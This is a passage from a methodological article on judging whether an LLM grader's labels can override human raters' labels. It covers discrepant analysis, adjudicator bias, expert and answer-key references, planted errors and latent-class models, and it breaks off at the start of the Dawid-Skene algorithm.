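Disputes in which neither side is right don't affect the gap in accuracy. GPT-4o therefore trailed the crowdworkers by (17 − 13)/200, or 2 percentage points, and o3-mini trailed them by 5.5 points. A split of 13 to 17 could easily occur by chance, so GPT-4o may have been just as accurate as the crowdworkers.

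With yes-or-no labels, one side must be right in every dispute, so a researcher can calculate the difference in accuracy from how often the grader and rater disagree and how often the grader is right when they do. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 1,000 items and the adjudicator sides with the grader on 60. The grader is then more accurate by (60 − 40)/1,000, or 2 percentage points, and letting it override the rater on every dispute would raise accuracy by that much. If the two were equally likely to be right in each dispute, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time.

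Adjudicating only the disagreements doesn't show how accurate the grader or the rater is overall. For example, they might agree on 900 of 1,000 items, with the grader right on 60 of the other 100 and the rater right on 40. If both are right on all 900 items where they agree, the grader is 96% accurate and the rater 94%. If both are wrong on 200 of those items, the figures are 76% and 74%.

Adding the disagreements decided in the LLMs' favor to the sentences on which they had matched the crowdworkers would put GPT-4o at 91% and o3-mini at 87.5%. Pietroń and colleagues called that conclusion premature because nobody had checked the matching labels. In their data, GPT-4o disagreed with the crowdworkers on 11 sentences where o3-mini had agreed with them. If the crowdworkers were wrong on any of these, o3-mini had made the same mistake, and a review of only o3-mini's disagreements would have missed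 it.

Some of GPT-4o's wins may also depend on a labeling convention. It often answered "no argument" when a sentence was argumentative but, out of context, could have supported either side. The researchers recommend that dataset builders publish rules for such borderline sentences. If the crowdworkers had no such rule, it is somewhat unfair to call their labels mistakes.

### Discrepant analysis

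DNA-amplification tests for infections created the same problem in medicine. Laboratories had been diagnosing some infections by culturing the microbe, and the new tests could detect infections that culture missed. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) describes the usual remedy, discrepant analysis. The laboratory runs a further test on specimens that were positive on the new test and negative on the reference test. If the further test is positive, the patient counts as infected, and the researchers recalculate the new test's sensitivity and specificity. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (Lipman and Astles, 1998) describes a version in which the laboratory also runs a further test on specimens that were negative on the new test and positive on the reference test.

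This procedure can raise the new test's measured accuracy but never lower it. After review, each disputed item either still counts against the new test or changes to count in its favour. Agreed items already count in its favour, and nobody re-examines them.

Even settling disputes at random would raise the grader's measured accuracy. In the example with 1,000 items and 100 disputes, the grader matches the rater on 900 items, so its measured accuracy starts at 90%. Coin flips would decide about 50 of the disputes in the grader's favor, raising its measured accuracy to about 95%, although the flips give no information about the items.

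McAdam (2000) warned microbiologists about the method in *Discrepant Analysis*, as new tests were arriving in their laboratories. Hadgu (2000) agreed in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, and credited McAdam's hypothetical example with showing that the method can markedly inflate estimates. In *Author's Reply* (2001), McAdam called it unacceptable because it is biased in favour of the test under evaluation. The US FDA also gives special attention to the practice and its problems in its guidance on reporting studies of diagnostic tests.

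The argument for discrepant analysis is that leaving the reference uncorrected also causes bias. Green and colleagues consider a new test that is more sensitive than its reference. Some infected patients will test positive only on the new test, and a plain comparison counts those correct results as false positives. Some researchers went further and claimed that discrepant analysis usually estimates specificity with less bias than culture does. Hadgu (2001) disputed that claim in *Discrepant analysis*.

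A made-up example shows what each side has right. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are infected. Culture detects 70 of the infections and gives no false alarms. The new test detects 90, misses cases independently of culture, and gives false alarms for 18 of the 900 healthy patients. It is then positive for 45 patients whose culture was negative, of whom 27 are infected and 18 are healthy. If the laboratory re-tests those 45, the estimates are:

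| | Sensitivity of the new test | Specificity of the new test |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Culture as the reference | 90.0% | 95.2% |
| After a further test that is always right | 92.8% | 98.0% |
| After a further test that repeats the new test's false alarms | 93.9% | 100.0% |

With a perfect further test, discrepant analysis corrects the specificity, as its defenders hoped, but it overstates the sensitivity because the three infections that both tests missed are never retested. If the further test uses similar chemistry and makes the same mistakes as the new test, all 18 false alarms are counted as infections, and the new test appears to give none. An LLM that adjudicates another LLM's disputes could hide its errors in the same way.

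### The same flaw in studies of LLM graders

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-judged labels in two datasets of news summaries. The labels record whether a summary contains a hallucination, meaning anything the article doesn't support. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same summaries. In one dataset, QAGS-C, at least one of them disagreed with the label on 41 of 235 summaries, and two adjudicators re-judged all 41.

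GPT-5 Mini matched 202 of the 235 original labels, or 86.0%. The adjudicators sided with it on 16 of its 33 disputes, so adjudicating only those disputes would have raised its measured accuracy to 92.8%. But Gemini disputed eight labels that GPT-5 Mini had accepted, and the adjudicators rejected six of those labels, which lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy to 90.2%. Labels that a grader accepts are usually more reliable than those it disputes, but a second grader can still expose errors among them.

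The accuracy gap between each LLM and the original labels is more robust, because it treats both sides alike. Adjudication favored GPT-5 Mini in 16 disputes and the original labels in 17, so the two were about equally accurate. It favored Gemini in 21 disputes and the labels in 8, which gave Gemini a 5.5-point lead in accuracy. Deciding the disputes by coin flip would have given both LLMs a gap of about zero, however much it raised their measured accuracy.

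In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) measured how much a grader gains from helping to choose which items an adjudicator sees. Annotators and a GPT-5 grader looked for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions, one section of text at a time. The researchers then pooled 834 sections for adjudication: 402 on which the annotators disagreed with one another, 389 in which only the grader reported an error, 35 in which everyone apparently missed an error the researchers had planted, and 8 in which annotators found an error and the grader did not.

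Medical experts and fact-checkers separately judged the whole pool. When the reference included only the annotators' unanimous labels, 2% of the errors the grader reported counted as real. Adding the experts' decisions raised this to 90%. The grader caught 71% of the errors in this larger reference, while an individual annotator caught 21%.

Cecil and Freedman then ran the same grader nine more times and scored it against the same reference. In a typical run, 82% of the errors it reported counted as real, and it caught 67% of the errors. The grader reported some errors in sections that no adjudicator had seen, and these counted as false alarms even if they were real. The original run had an advantage because experts had considered everything it reported. In the new runs, the grader still caught far more errors than an annotator did.

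Computing the gap correctly requires re-judging disagreements in both directions. Cecil and Freedman also took 124 sections from MedExpert, another dataset of medical answers, on which the grader disagreed with the existing labels:

| | Sections | Experts sided with the grader | Experts sided with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the grader reported an error | 65 | 51 (78%) | 14 |
| Only the label recorded an error | 59 | 27 (46%) | 32 |
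| Total | 124 | 78 (63%) | 46 |

The grader was right in 63% of all disputes over added and removed errors, but in nearly four in five of those where it had added an error. Checking only the added errors would therefore have overstated how often it was right. On these sections, letting the grader add errors but not remove them would have been better than a full override. It would have corrected 51 labels and made 14 wrong, for a net gain of 37, compared with 32 for a full override.

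These figures may not carry over to the rest of MedExpert, because the 124 sections are only some of the disagreements. The experts also took a broader view of what counts as an error than MedExpert's annotators, who were interested in mistakes that might cause clinical harm. Some of the errors the grader added seemed minor, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a prenatal test. The annotators may have been right to leave those out under the original rules.

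### When the adjudicator is wrong

So far the calculations have treated the adjudicator's decisions as correct. Suppose instead that the adjudicator picks the wrong side in a share e of disputes, whoever is right. On average, the measured gap is then

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

If the grader is right on 60 of 100 disputes and the adjudicator's error rate, e, is 20%, the adjudicator correctly credits the grader with 48 wins and wrongly credits it with 8 more. The grader appears to win 56, so a 2-point lead looks like 1.2 points. At e = 50%, the adjudicator is guessing at random and the gap disappears. Careless but impartial adjudicators make the grader and the rater look closer in accuracy than they are, but on average they do not make the worse one look better.

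Having two adjudicators judge the same disputes gives a rough idea of how much the gap has shrunk. If each is wrong equally often and their errors are independent, the share A of yes-or-no items on which they agree satisfies

(1 − 2e)² = 2A − 1

Two of Cecil and Freedman's fact-checkers judged the same section in 203 cases and agreed in 67.5% of them. At that rate of agreement, a gap measured with one such fact-checker would be about six tenths of the true gap (√(2 × 0.675 − 1) ≈ 0.59).

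The medical experts agreed more often, on 81% of 114 sections, but nearly always because both found an error. Both found no error in only two sections, and Krippendorff's alpha was just 0.05. Two experts who reported errors in most sections without reading carefully could produce similar figures.

Errors that favour one side are more dangerous. Suppose the rater is right on 60 of the 100 disputes, so the grader is 2 points worse. The adjudicator is otherwise accurate but sees the grader's explanations and accepts a wrong one 34% of the time, the rate at which raters in Zheng and colleagues' test were willing to change their choice after seeing GPT-4's judgement. The grader keeps its 40 real wins and gains about 20 false ones, so it appears to win 60 to 40 and to be 2 points better than the rater.

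Atasoy and colleagues' adjudicators faced this risk. They were two of the paper's authors, and for each summary they saw the original label, both LLMs' reasons and the exact words that an LLM had marked as unsupported. Judging independently, they agreed on 88% of the QAGS-C conflicts and 83% of those they checked in the other dataset, SummEval. They discussed the rest, and a vote among five labels, two of them from the LLMs, settled any remaining disagreements.

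For SummEval, the adjudicators re-judged the first 100 of 242 conflicts. Across the two datasets, they sided with the LLM or LLMs disputing the label in 72 of 78 cases where the LLMs had reported a hallucination, but in only 28 of 63 where the LLMs had found none. The original annotators may have overlooked many small errors, which are easier to see once someone has pointed to the words. But a quoted phrase and a fluent reason can also make a harmless paraphrase look wrong. The adjudicators used their own definitions of a hallucination, so no written rule constrained their judgments.

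In Cecil and Freedman's study, medical experts judged each section before reading any comments on it, and again after reading the comments from the annotators and the grader. Before the comments, the experts found an error in 65% of judgements, said they needed to do some research in 12%, and found no error in 22%. After the comments, they found an error in 85%. This included nearly all of the cases they had wanted to research and about a third of those where they had first found no error, though most of the errors in this last group were minor.

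The first stage is therefore the better evidence for the grader. Experts found an error in about two thirds of cases without prompting from it, even though at least one annotator had passed many of those sections. The additional 20 points are harder to interpret, because both good advice and undue influence would produce them. Researchers could tell these apart by attaching plausible but false comments to sections known to be correct and counting how often experts accept them.

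### Safeguards

*JEV-as-a-Judge* took more precautions than the other studies. It compared GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with JEV, a cheaper grader that gives only a verdict and its probabilities and can pass doubtful items to a stronger grader. The 163 disputed items came from 990 drawn from three benchmarks. Exactly one of the two graders matched the benchmark's label on 108 of them, and neither did on 55. The researchers mixed the disputed items with the 20 undisputed items used as controls.

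A member of the research team judged all 183 items without seeing the labels, the graders' verdicts or which items were controls. Where an item contained two responses, the researchers sometimes swapped their order so that position wouldn't reveal the earlier judgments. The adjudicator also had no explanations from the graders to read. Atasoy and colleagues could have prevented explanations from influencing their adjudicators by having them choose a label before reading the LLMs' reasons.

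Including items with agreed labels as controls matters because adjudicators who know that every item is in dispute may go looking for mistakes. If they also reject many agreed labels, their decisions on the disputed ones deserve less trust. In the JEV study, the final human labels matched 18 of the 20 agreed labels and were undecided on the other two. This is reassuring about the adjudicator but is weak evidence about agreed labels in general, because finding no mistakes in 20 random items is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

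A larger random sample of agreed items would also fix the main flaw of discrepant analysis. In the example with 900 agreed items and 100 disputes, the grader wins 60 of the disputes. If researchers re-judge 200 of the agreed items and find that 10 are wrong, about 45 of the 900 are probably wrong. The grader is then right on 855 + 60 items, or 91.5%, and the rater on 855 + 40, or 89.5%. The grader's lead is still 2 points, but researchers can now estimate how accurate each one is. Where even an expert's re-judgement is unreliable, researchers need the statistical models covered in a later section.

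An adjudicator should also be able to leave an item undecided. The JEV study allowed "both acceptable", "neither acceptable" and "cannot determine" for pairs of responses, and 36 of the 183 final decisions used one of these labels, which count for neither side. Forcing a choice would have turned those decisions into wins and losses that depended on how the adjudicator breaks ties.

Blinding does not help if the adjudicator shares the raters' misconception. Suppose that the grader is right on 60 of 100 disputes, and that in 30 of those the rater believed a common myth. An adjudicator who also believes the myth will side with the rater on those 30. The grader is then judged right on only 30 disputes and the rater on 70, so the grader's 2-point lead becomes a 4-point deficit. Adjudicators therefore need more knowledge, more time or better tools than the raters had. In the JEV study they could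 consult reference works, use a calculator and run code, but could not ask an LLM. Cecil and Freedman's fact-checkers had to find published evidence for their decisions.

The JEV study still had weaknesses. The protocol called for a second person to judge every item, but the researchers used an LLM, Claude Fable 5.1, instead. Its verdicts were used only to identify disagreements with the human adjudicator. An author settled the 39 disagreements after seeing the overall results, but not the labels or verdicts for individual items. Nobody rechecked the items on which Claude and the adjudicator agreed, so any mistakes they shared went uncorrected. Both people who made the decisions also belonged to the research team.

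The study's main result concerns the two graders. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions in subjects such as logic, maths and coding, the humans sided with GPT-6 in 57 of its 69 disputes with JEV and with JEV in one. For an override, the more useful comparison is between GPT-6 and the benchmark labels, which can be worked out from the published counts for two of the benchmarks:

| | Items | Labels GPT-6 disputed | GPT-6 right | Label right | Undecided | Accuracy gap |
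|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 240 | 32 | 28 | 3 | 1 | +10.4 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 24 | 2 | 5 | 17 | −0.9 points |

The HaluEval labels record whether a piece of evidence supports an answer, and most of the labels that GPT-6 corrected had marked a supported answer as hallucinated. Letting GPT-6 override the HaluEval labels would have removed most of the mistakes among the disputed items. On JudgeBench, it would have corrected two labels but replaced five that were already correct, and in most of the disputes the adjudicators could not tell which answer was better. Because these are benchmark labels rather than individual raters' judgments, the figures don't show how GPT-6 would compare with a particular person. They do show that letting the same grader override the labels can be justified in one dataset and not in another.

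## Tests against a better reference than ordinary raters

Researchers can establish the right label first and score both the grader and the raters against it, instead of adjudicating disagreements afterward. The label comes from a source more reliable than ordinary raters, which may be an expert's grade, a checkable answer, or an error that the researchers planted. As in Calderon and colleagues' variant with known answers, a grader can then improve its score by contradicting a panel that is wrong. This design avoids the main flaw of discrepant analysis because the researchers also score the items on which the grader and the raters agree.

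### Expert grades

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), the American research organisation RAND used expert grades to compare LLM graders with people who lacked the relevant training. Two or three experts had marked each of the school students' essays from 1 to 6, and three biologists with doctorates had graded 48 answers to specialised biology questions. Three administrative assistants marked a sample of the essays, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded the 48 answers. Both groups of assistants used the same rubrics as the LLMs.

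The error measure was the normalised mean absolute error, the average distance between a grade and the expert grade as a share of the marking scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, being one mark off on average is an error of 10%.

Dev and colleagues compared the non-experts with GPT-4.1, which received the whole rubric in a single prompt. More elaborate methods, such as splitting the rubric into weighted sub-criteria or having software optimise the prompt, generally did no better than the single prompt and sometimes did much worse. On essays, GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than the non-experts' 16%. The difference is statistically significant but is less than a fifth of a mark.

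The biology result depended on the analysis. In the simplest one, GPT-4.1's error was 5.3 points below the non-experts' 18.7%, a statistically significant difference. After Dev and colleagues controlled for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 points and could easily have been due to chance.

These results somewhat support letting GPT-4.1 override an administrative assistant's essay mark, since its marks were closer to the experts'. But three people per task are too few to represent non-experts in general, and Dev and colleagues call this part of their work a small, preliminary pilot. The comparison cannot support overriding the experts, because it uses their grades as the standard.

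### Questions the grader cannot answer

A checkable answer is a more reliable reference than an expert's impression. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 business and finance questions with unambiguous answers and worked solutions. Each question took about an hour to write and verify. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and had six LLMs answer all 200, producing 1,200 responses. Three people judged each response against the solution and failed it if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses that had no clear majority verdict.

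Five of the six LLMs also served as graders. Since each had answered the questions itself, the researchers knew which ones it could get right. They gave the graders either no reference solution, the grader's own answer as the reference, or the human-written solution. These are the kappas between GPT-4o and the human judges:

| GPT-4o's task | Had GPT-4o answered correctly? | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written solution |
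|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the correct one of two responses | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Pick the correct one of two responses | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Judge a single response | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Judge a single response | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o judged pairs fairly well when it could answer the question itself and poorly when it could not. It did even worse when its own wrong answer was the reference. Using a human-written solution as the reference removed most of the gap between questions it could answer and those it could not. The other four graders showed the same broad pattern, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could judge better with human-written solutions than GPT-4o did without them.

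The solutions helped mainly because they were correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five graders' agreement with the human judges had a kappa of 0.69 when the graders were given human-written solutions and 0.61 when they were given GPT-4o's own human-verified solutions, and the margins of error overlap. Some of this agreement arose because the human judges worked from the same written solutions, so a mistake in one could have led people and graders to the same wrong verdict.

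For overrides, the difficulty is that people most want a second opinion on hard questions, where raters make most of their mistakes, and a grader without a reference is least reliable there too. Suppose a rater is right on 85% of 100 answers. The grader is right on 95% of the 70 answers to questions it can solve and on 55% of the 30 others, and its errors are independent of the rater's:

| | Answers | Only the grader right | Only the rater right | Effect of an override |
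|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the grader can solve | 70 | 10.0 | 3.0 | +7 |
| Questions it cannot solve | 30 | 2.5 | 11.5 | −9 |
| All | 100 | 12.5 | 14.5 | −2 |

Always using the grader's label would lower accuracy from 85% to 83%. Using it only on questions the grader can solve would raise accuracy to 92%. A validation study would not reveal this if it reported one figure for all 100 answers or sampled mostly easy questions.

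Someone has to check the grader's answers to find out which questions it can solve, and that person might as well give the grader a verified solution. One solution works for every response to the same question, so this takes much less work than having an expert judge each response. When a grader with a verified solution overrules a rater, its authority comes largely from whoever verified the solution.

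### Graders that accept too much

Some tasks have no single correct answer to write down in advance. A teacher, for instance, could give many different pieces of useful advice on a student's faulty program. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 LLMs write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high-school assignments, then had the same LLMs judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the LLMs, counting a piece as invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code the student had not written. They labelled 453 of 5,973 pieces (7.6%) as invalid.

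Most of the graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%).

A typical grader has high overall accuracy but misses most invalid feedback. In 1,000 pieces of feedback with the same share of errors, about 924 would be valid and 76 invalid. A grader that accepts 96% of the valid ones and rejects 25% of the invalid ones would be right on 887 + 19 = 906, fewer than the 924 it would get right by accepting everything.

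Such a grader's acceptance should almost never override a rater's rejection. The grader accepts 96% of valid feedback but also 75% of invalid feedback, so its acceptance is only weak evidence that feedback is valid. If 90% of a rater's rejections are correct and the grader's errors are independent of the rater's, the grader's acceptance lowers the chance that a rejected piece of feedback is invalid only from 90% to about 88%.

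A rejection by the grader is more informative, because the grader rejects invalid feedback about six times as often as valid feedback (25% against 4%). If 3% of the feedback that a rater accepts is invalid, about 16% of the accepted feedback that the grader rejects will be invalid. This is a good reason for a second look but not for an override, which would be wrong about five times out of six.

Combining the 14 graders helped only a little. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues did better by marking feedback as invalid if at least four graders rejected it, which raised the share to 30.9% while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. They needed the human labels to find that four worked best.

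The graders often made the same mistakes. If each had missed 75% of the invalid feedback independently of the others, all 14 would have missed the same piece less than 2% of the time. In fact, this happened with at least a quarter of the invalid pieces (the paper gives 26% in one place and 29% in another). More graders of the same kind would not have caught those mistakes.

Jain and colleagues also used the human labels to correct for the graders' leniency. If a share g of a model's feedback is valid, a grader should accept

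P = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)

where TPR and TNR are its sensitivity and specificity, with valid feedback counted as positive. With the rates in the example above, feedback that is 92.4% valid would appear to be 94.4% valid. The researchers estimated every grader's rates from the labelled feedback of five LLMs and used them to predict g for the sixth. The error was about 1.2 percentage points, compared with a maximum of 2.8 for the four-vote rule. This is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show which pieces of feedback the graders got wrong, so it can't justify changing any individual label.

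### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers who plant an error in an item know where it is without relying on a rater to find it. This let Cecil and Freedman count errors in medical answers that both the annotators and the grader had missed. But planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones, so a grader may catch a different share of natural errors. An item with no planted error may also contain a natural one, so the method is less suited to counting false alarms.

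Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, planted errors by making small edits to scientific claims. The graders judged whether each claim went further than its evidence. Some edits made the claim cover more cases, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins". Others made it more confident, for example by removing the word "may". Either kind of edit should change the verdict. A third group changed only the formatting, word order or formality, and should leave the verdict unchanged.

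This gives two measures of a grader:

S = share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes

Neither measure is enough alone. A grader that gives every claim the same verdict has a perfect S of 1 but an R of 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Most studies of grader bias measure only S, by checking whether a verdict stays the same when the length, layout or order of the answers changes.

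An LLM wrote the edits, but people decided whether each one should change the verdict. Three annotators compared the original and edited claims without knowing which was which. The researchers kept a relevant edit only if at least two annotators agreed that it made the claim go further beyond the evidence. They kept 246 of 288 relevant edits and 96 of 190 irrelevant ones.

Seven LLMs graded the claims on a numerical scale. The researchers turned these scores into verdicts using a cut-off for each grader that kept S at 0.90 or above. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, so the graders' verdicts were stable but missed about two in three of the relevant changes. The rates varied with the type of edit:

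| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "most" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to another domain | Yes | 44.5% |
| Delete the conditions under which the effect appeared | Yes | 37.9% |
| Present one observation as a general truth | Yes | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier, such as "substantially" | Yes | 23.5% |
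| Remove a hedge, such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Change the formality | No | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | No | 2.9% |

The graders responded to a claim's meaning to some extent, since relevant edits changed their verdicts nearly six times as often as irrelevant ones. R was also low partly because of the cut-off. A less strict one would have caught more relevant edits, but it would also have produced more reactions to irrelevant ones. The seven graders were mostly small or inexpensive models. The best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.561, while Llama 4 Scout had only 0.093.

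The high S of 0.945 has a limitation too, because it provides little evidence about bias towards length. Chen and colleagues had planned to include edits that lengthened a claim without changing its meaning, but they had to drop them all because the annotators could not agree on whether the meaning had stayed the same.

A rater who misses that "may" has been dropped from a claim is making a mistake that an attentive reader could correct. These graders would usually miss it too, and their consistent verdicts on reformatted claims would not reveal this. Before letting a grader override anyone on a quality such as overclaiming, a developer could plant errors of this kind in sample items and measure how many the grader and the raters each catch.

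Agreement with human votes may not expose a grader's reliance on surface features. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that used only features such as the answers' length, punctuation and formatting. These predictors reproduced 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench, compared with 50% for guessing. A grader that relied only on such features would therefore score considerably better than chance in an agreement study.

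The 67.4% does not prove that people voted on appearance. Better answers may also be longer and better organised, so a person who judged only the content would cast many of the same votes. Chen and colleagues could not separate these explanations, but a study could do so by changing only the layout or length of an answer and asking people to vote again.

Attempts to remove a surface bias can also reverse it. RewardBench, a benchmark for models that predict human preferences, limits the length of the preferred answers to keep models from scoring well by favoring long ones. Chen and colleagues found that, with this limit, always choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time.

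### Good answers to the wrong question

A grader can also follow its instructions well and still produce the wrong labels, because the instructions describe a different quality from the one the study is about. Suppose the question is which king dissolved England's monasteries, and the answer key contains only "Henry VIII". A model answers "Henry VIII, who came to the throne in 1509". The date is right but isn't in the key. A grader told to check facts should pass this answer, while one told to check whether the key supports the whole answer should fail it.

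Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much this matters. One person labelled 900 short answers for factual correctness, using the answer key first and outside sources where the key was not enough. A second person independently labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.81. Seven LLMs then graded the 900 answers under different prompts. One prompt asked whether an answer was faithful to the key. Another asked whether it was factually correct and explained that an answer missing from the key is not necessarily false.

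The effect was largest for GPT-5.4:

| Prompt | Kappa with the human labels, by the model that wrote the answers | Correct answers marked as hallucinations | Hallucinations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the key | 0.02 to 0.31 | 381 of 499 | 4 of 401 |
| Factual correctness | 0.62 to 0.78 | 76 of 499 | 47 of 401 |

GPT-5.4 had the same knowledge under both prompts and judged the same answers. It would have been wrong to conclude from the low kappas under the first prompt that it was a poor grader, or from its strictness that it was finding errors the human had missed. Letting it override the human with that prompt would have turned hundreds of correct labels into incorrect ones.

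The wording of the criterion mattered more than the amount of detail in the prompt. In a separate test with GPT-5-mini, a longer, more structured version of the faithfulness prompt did not help, while a brief version of the correctness prompt worked about as well as the full one. Claude Opus 4.7 had kappas of about 0.7 even under the faithfulness prompt, apparently because it interpreted the same instructions more loosely. Developers therefore can't assume that a capable grader will interpret an ambiguous criterion as intended, or that two capable graders will interpret it the same way.

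A mistake of this kind led one researcher to withdraw a published conclusion. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, studied teams of three LLM agents that planned a trip. He gave the booking agent the wrong destination, and a grader flagged every statement in the agents' messages that contradicted the facts. In June 2026, Rodrigues reported that showing agents each other's messages raised the hallucination rate, and he concluded that the planted error was spreading through the team.

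But the grader had instructions to flag any incompatible statement, so it counted warnings such as "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" as hallucinations, even though an agent that writes this has noticed the error. Agents who see each other's messages have more opportunities to write such warnings.

The June runs had not kept the agents' messages, so Rodrigues re-examined 1,832 messages from a later version of the experiment. Three LLMs labelled whether each message asserted a wrong fact as its own or only attributed it to someone else. The original score was roughly the sum of the two, so its change splits into two parts:

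change in wrong facts mentioned = change in wrong facts asserted + change in wrong facts attributed

0.200 = −0.021 + 0.220 (the figures are rounded)

The whole increase came from agents reporting what someone else had claimed. Of the 50 messages the booking agent's teammates sent after they could see its messages, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source, one gave the correct destination, and none asserted the wrong one. When Rodrigues scored the new labels by the original rule, they largely matched the original grader's verdicts (kappa 0.71), so that grader had mostly followed its instructions.

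The replacement labels also come from LLMs, and nobody has yet checked them against human labels. The main comparison includes only ten trials in which agents saw all of each other's messages, and later trials gave mixed results. When a different LLM ran the agents, 2 of 40 teammate messages asserted the wrong destination. Some errors may therefore still spread between agents, but the original score could not have shown this.

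Rodrigues's case also shows a limit of planted errors. He knew exactly which fact was wrong and who had received it, but he still needed someone to judge what each agent had done with it. Knowing whether "Lisbon" is the right city isn't enough to determine whether a sentence containing "Lisbon" is a mistake.

### Faulty answer keys

A checkable answer is a better reference only if someone has checked it. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed GPT-4's reference solutions to MT-Bench's 40 maths and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. They rewrote these solutions before using them. Automatic tests of computer programs can also be faulty, for example if they reject a working program because it lacks a function name that the task never specified.

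A faulty key can do more harm than having no key. Krumdick and colleagues altered human-written solutions so that they looked much the same but reached the wrong answer. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five graders had these kappas with the human judges:

| Reference given to the graders | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Human-written solution | 0.69 |
| Solution to an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
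| Human-written solution with a planted error | 0.21 |

The graders mostly ignored a solution to the wrong question, but a plausible wrong solution led them to mark correct responses wrong. Raters who trusted the same wrong solution would probably make the same mistakes, so comparing their labels with the graders' would not expose the errors.

Graders sometimes noticed that the altered solution was wrong and passed a correct response anyway, which was a justified override of the answer key. But in most cases where graders passed a response that contradicted the altered solution, they had made a reasoning error, such as claiming that the response matched the solution. A grader's disagreement with a key is therefore a reason to check the key, but only weak evidence that the key is wrong.

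The answer key for questions like these is straightforward to check. Someone who has seen neither the key nor the grader's verdict can rework the question or run the program. If the key is wrong, it is better to correct it and regrade every response to that question than to override only the label that raised the doubt, because the error has probably affected other responses too.

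## Statistical models for when no label can be trusted

Sometimes the experts disagree, no answer key exists, and a new adjudicator would be no more reliable than the existing raters. Statistical models can still estimate how accurate each labeller is, but only by assuming something about how the labellers' errors are related. It is often impossible to test that assumption using the labels alone.

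### Why one rater and one grader are not enough

Take again the 100 answers that a rater and a grader both labelled. They both passed 76 and both failed 12, the grader alone passed 8, and the rater alone passed 4. Very different pairs of labellers could have produced these counts:

| | Answers truly correct | Rater's sensitivity / specificity | Grader's sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
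| The rater is never wrong | 80% | 100% / 100% | 95% / 60% |
| The grader is never wrong | 84% | 90% / 75% | 100% / 100% |
| Both make mistakes | 80% | 96% / 83% | 98% / 72% |

The rater is right in all 12 disputes in the first case, none in the second and about half in the third.

There are five unknowns here: the share of answers that are truly correct, and a sensitivity and a specificity for each labeller. The data consist of four proportions that add up to 1, so only three are free to vary. Labelling a million more answers would make those three more precise but would not show which row is true. Neither labeller's accuracy is identifiable here, meaning that even unlimited data would not narrow it down to one value.

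A study that uses the rater as its reference assumes the first row. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, mention that when researchers take a physician's diagnosis as correct, a diagnostic computer, an older kind of automated grader, appears to make more errors than it does.

### A third labeller or a second population

A third labeller can supply the missing information. In *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (1988), Walter and Irwig count seven unknowns for three labellers and seven free proportions in the data, just enough to estimate them. The count assumes conditional independence, meaning that the labellers' errors are unrelated once the true label is fixed.

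The method is easiest to follow when each labeller is equally accurate on positive and negative items. If labellers 1 and 2 have accuracies a₁ and a₂, the share A₁₂ of items on which they agree satisfies

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Writing the same equation for the other two pairs and combining all three gives

(2a₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

Suppose a grader agrees with one rater on 78% of items and with another on 74%, and the raters agree with each other on 71%. The right-hand side is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so 2a₁ − 1 is 0.8 and the grader is 90% accurate, a result that requires no true labels. But −0.8 also solves the equation, which would make the grader 10% accurate and both raters worse than chance, so the researcher must rule that out on other grounds.

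Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a general version for errors in patient records, which also handles more than two categories. It works by repeated guessing:

1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
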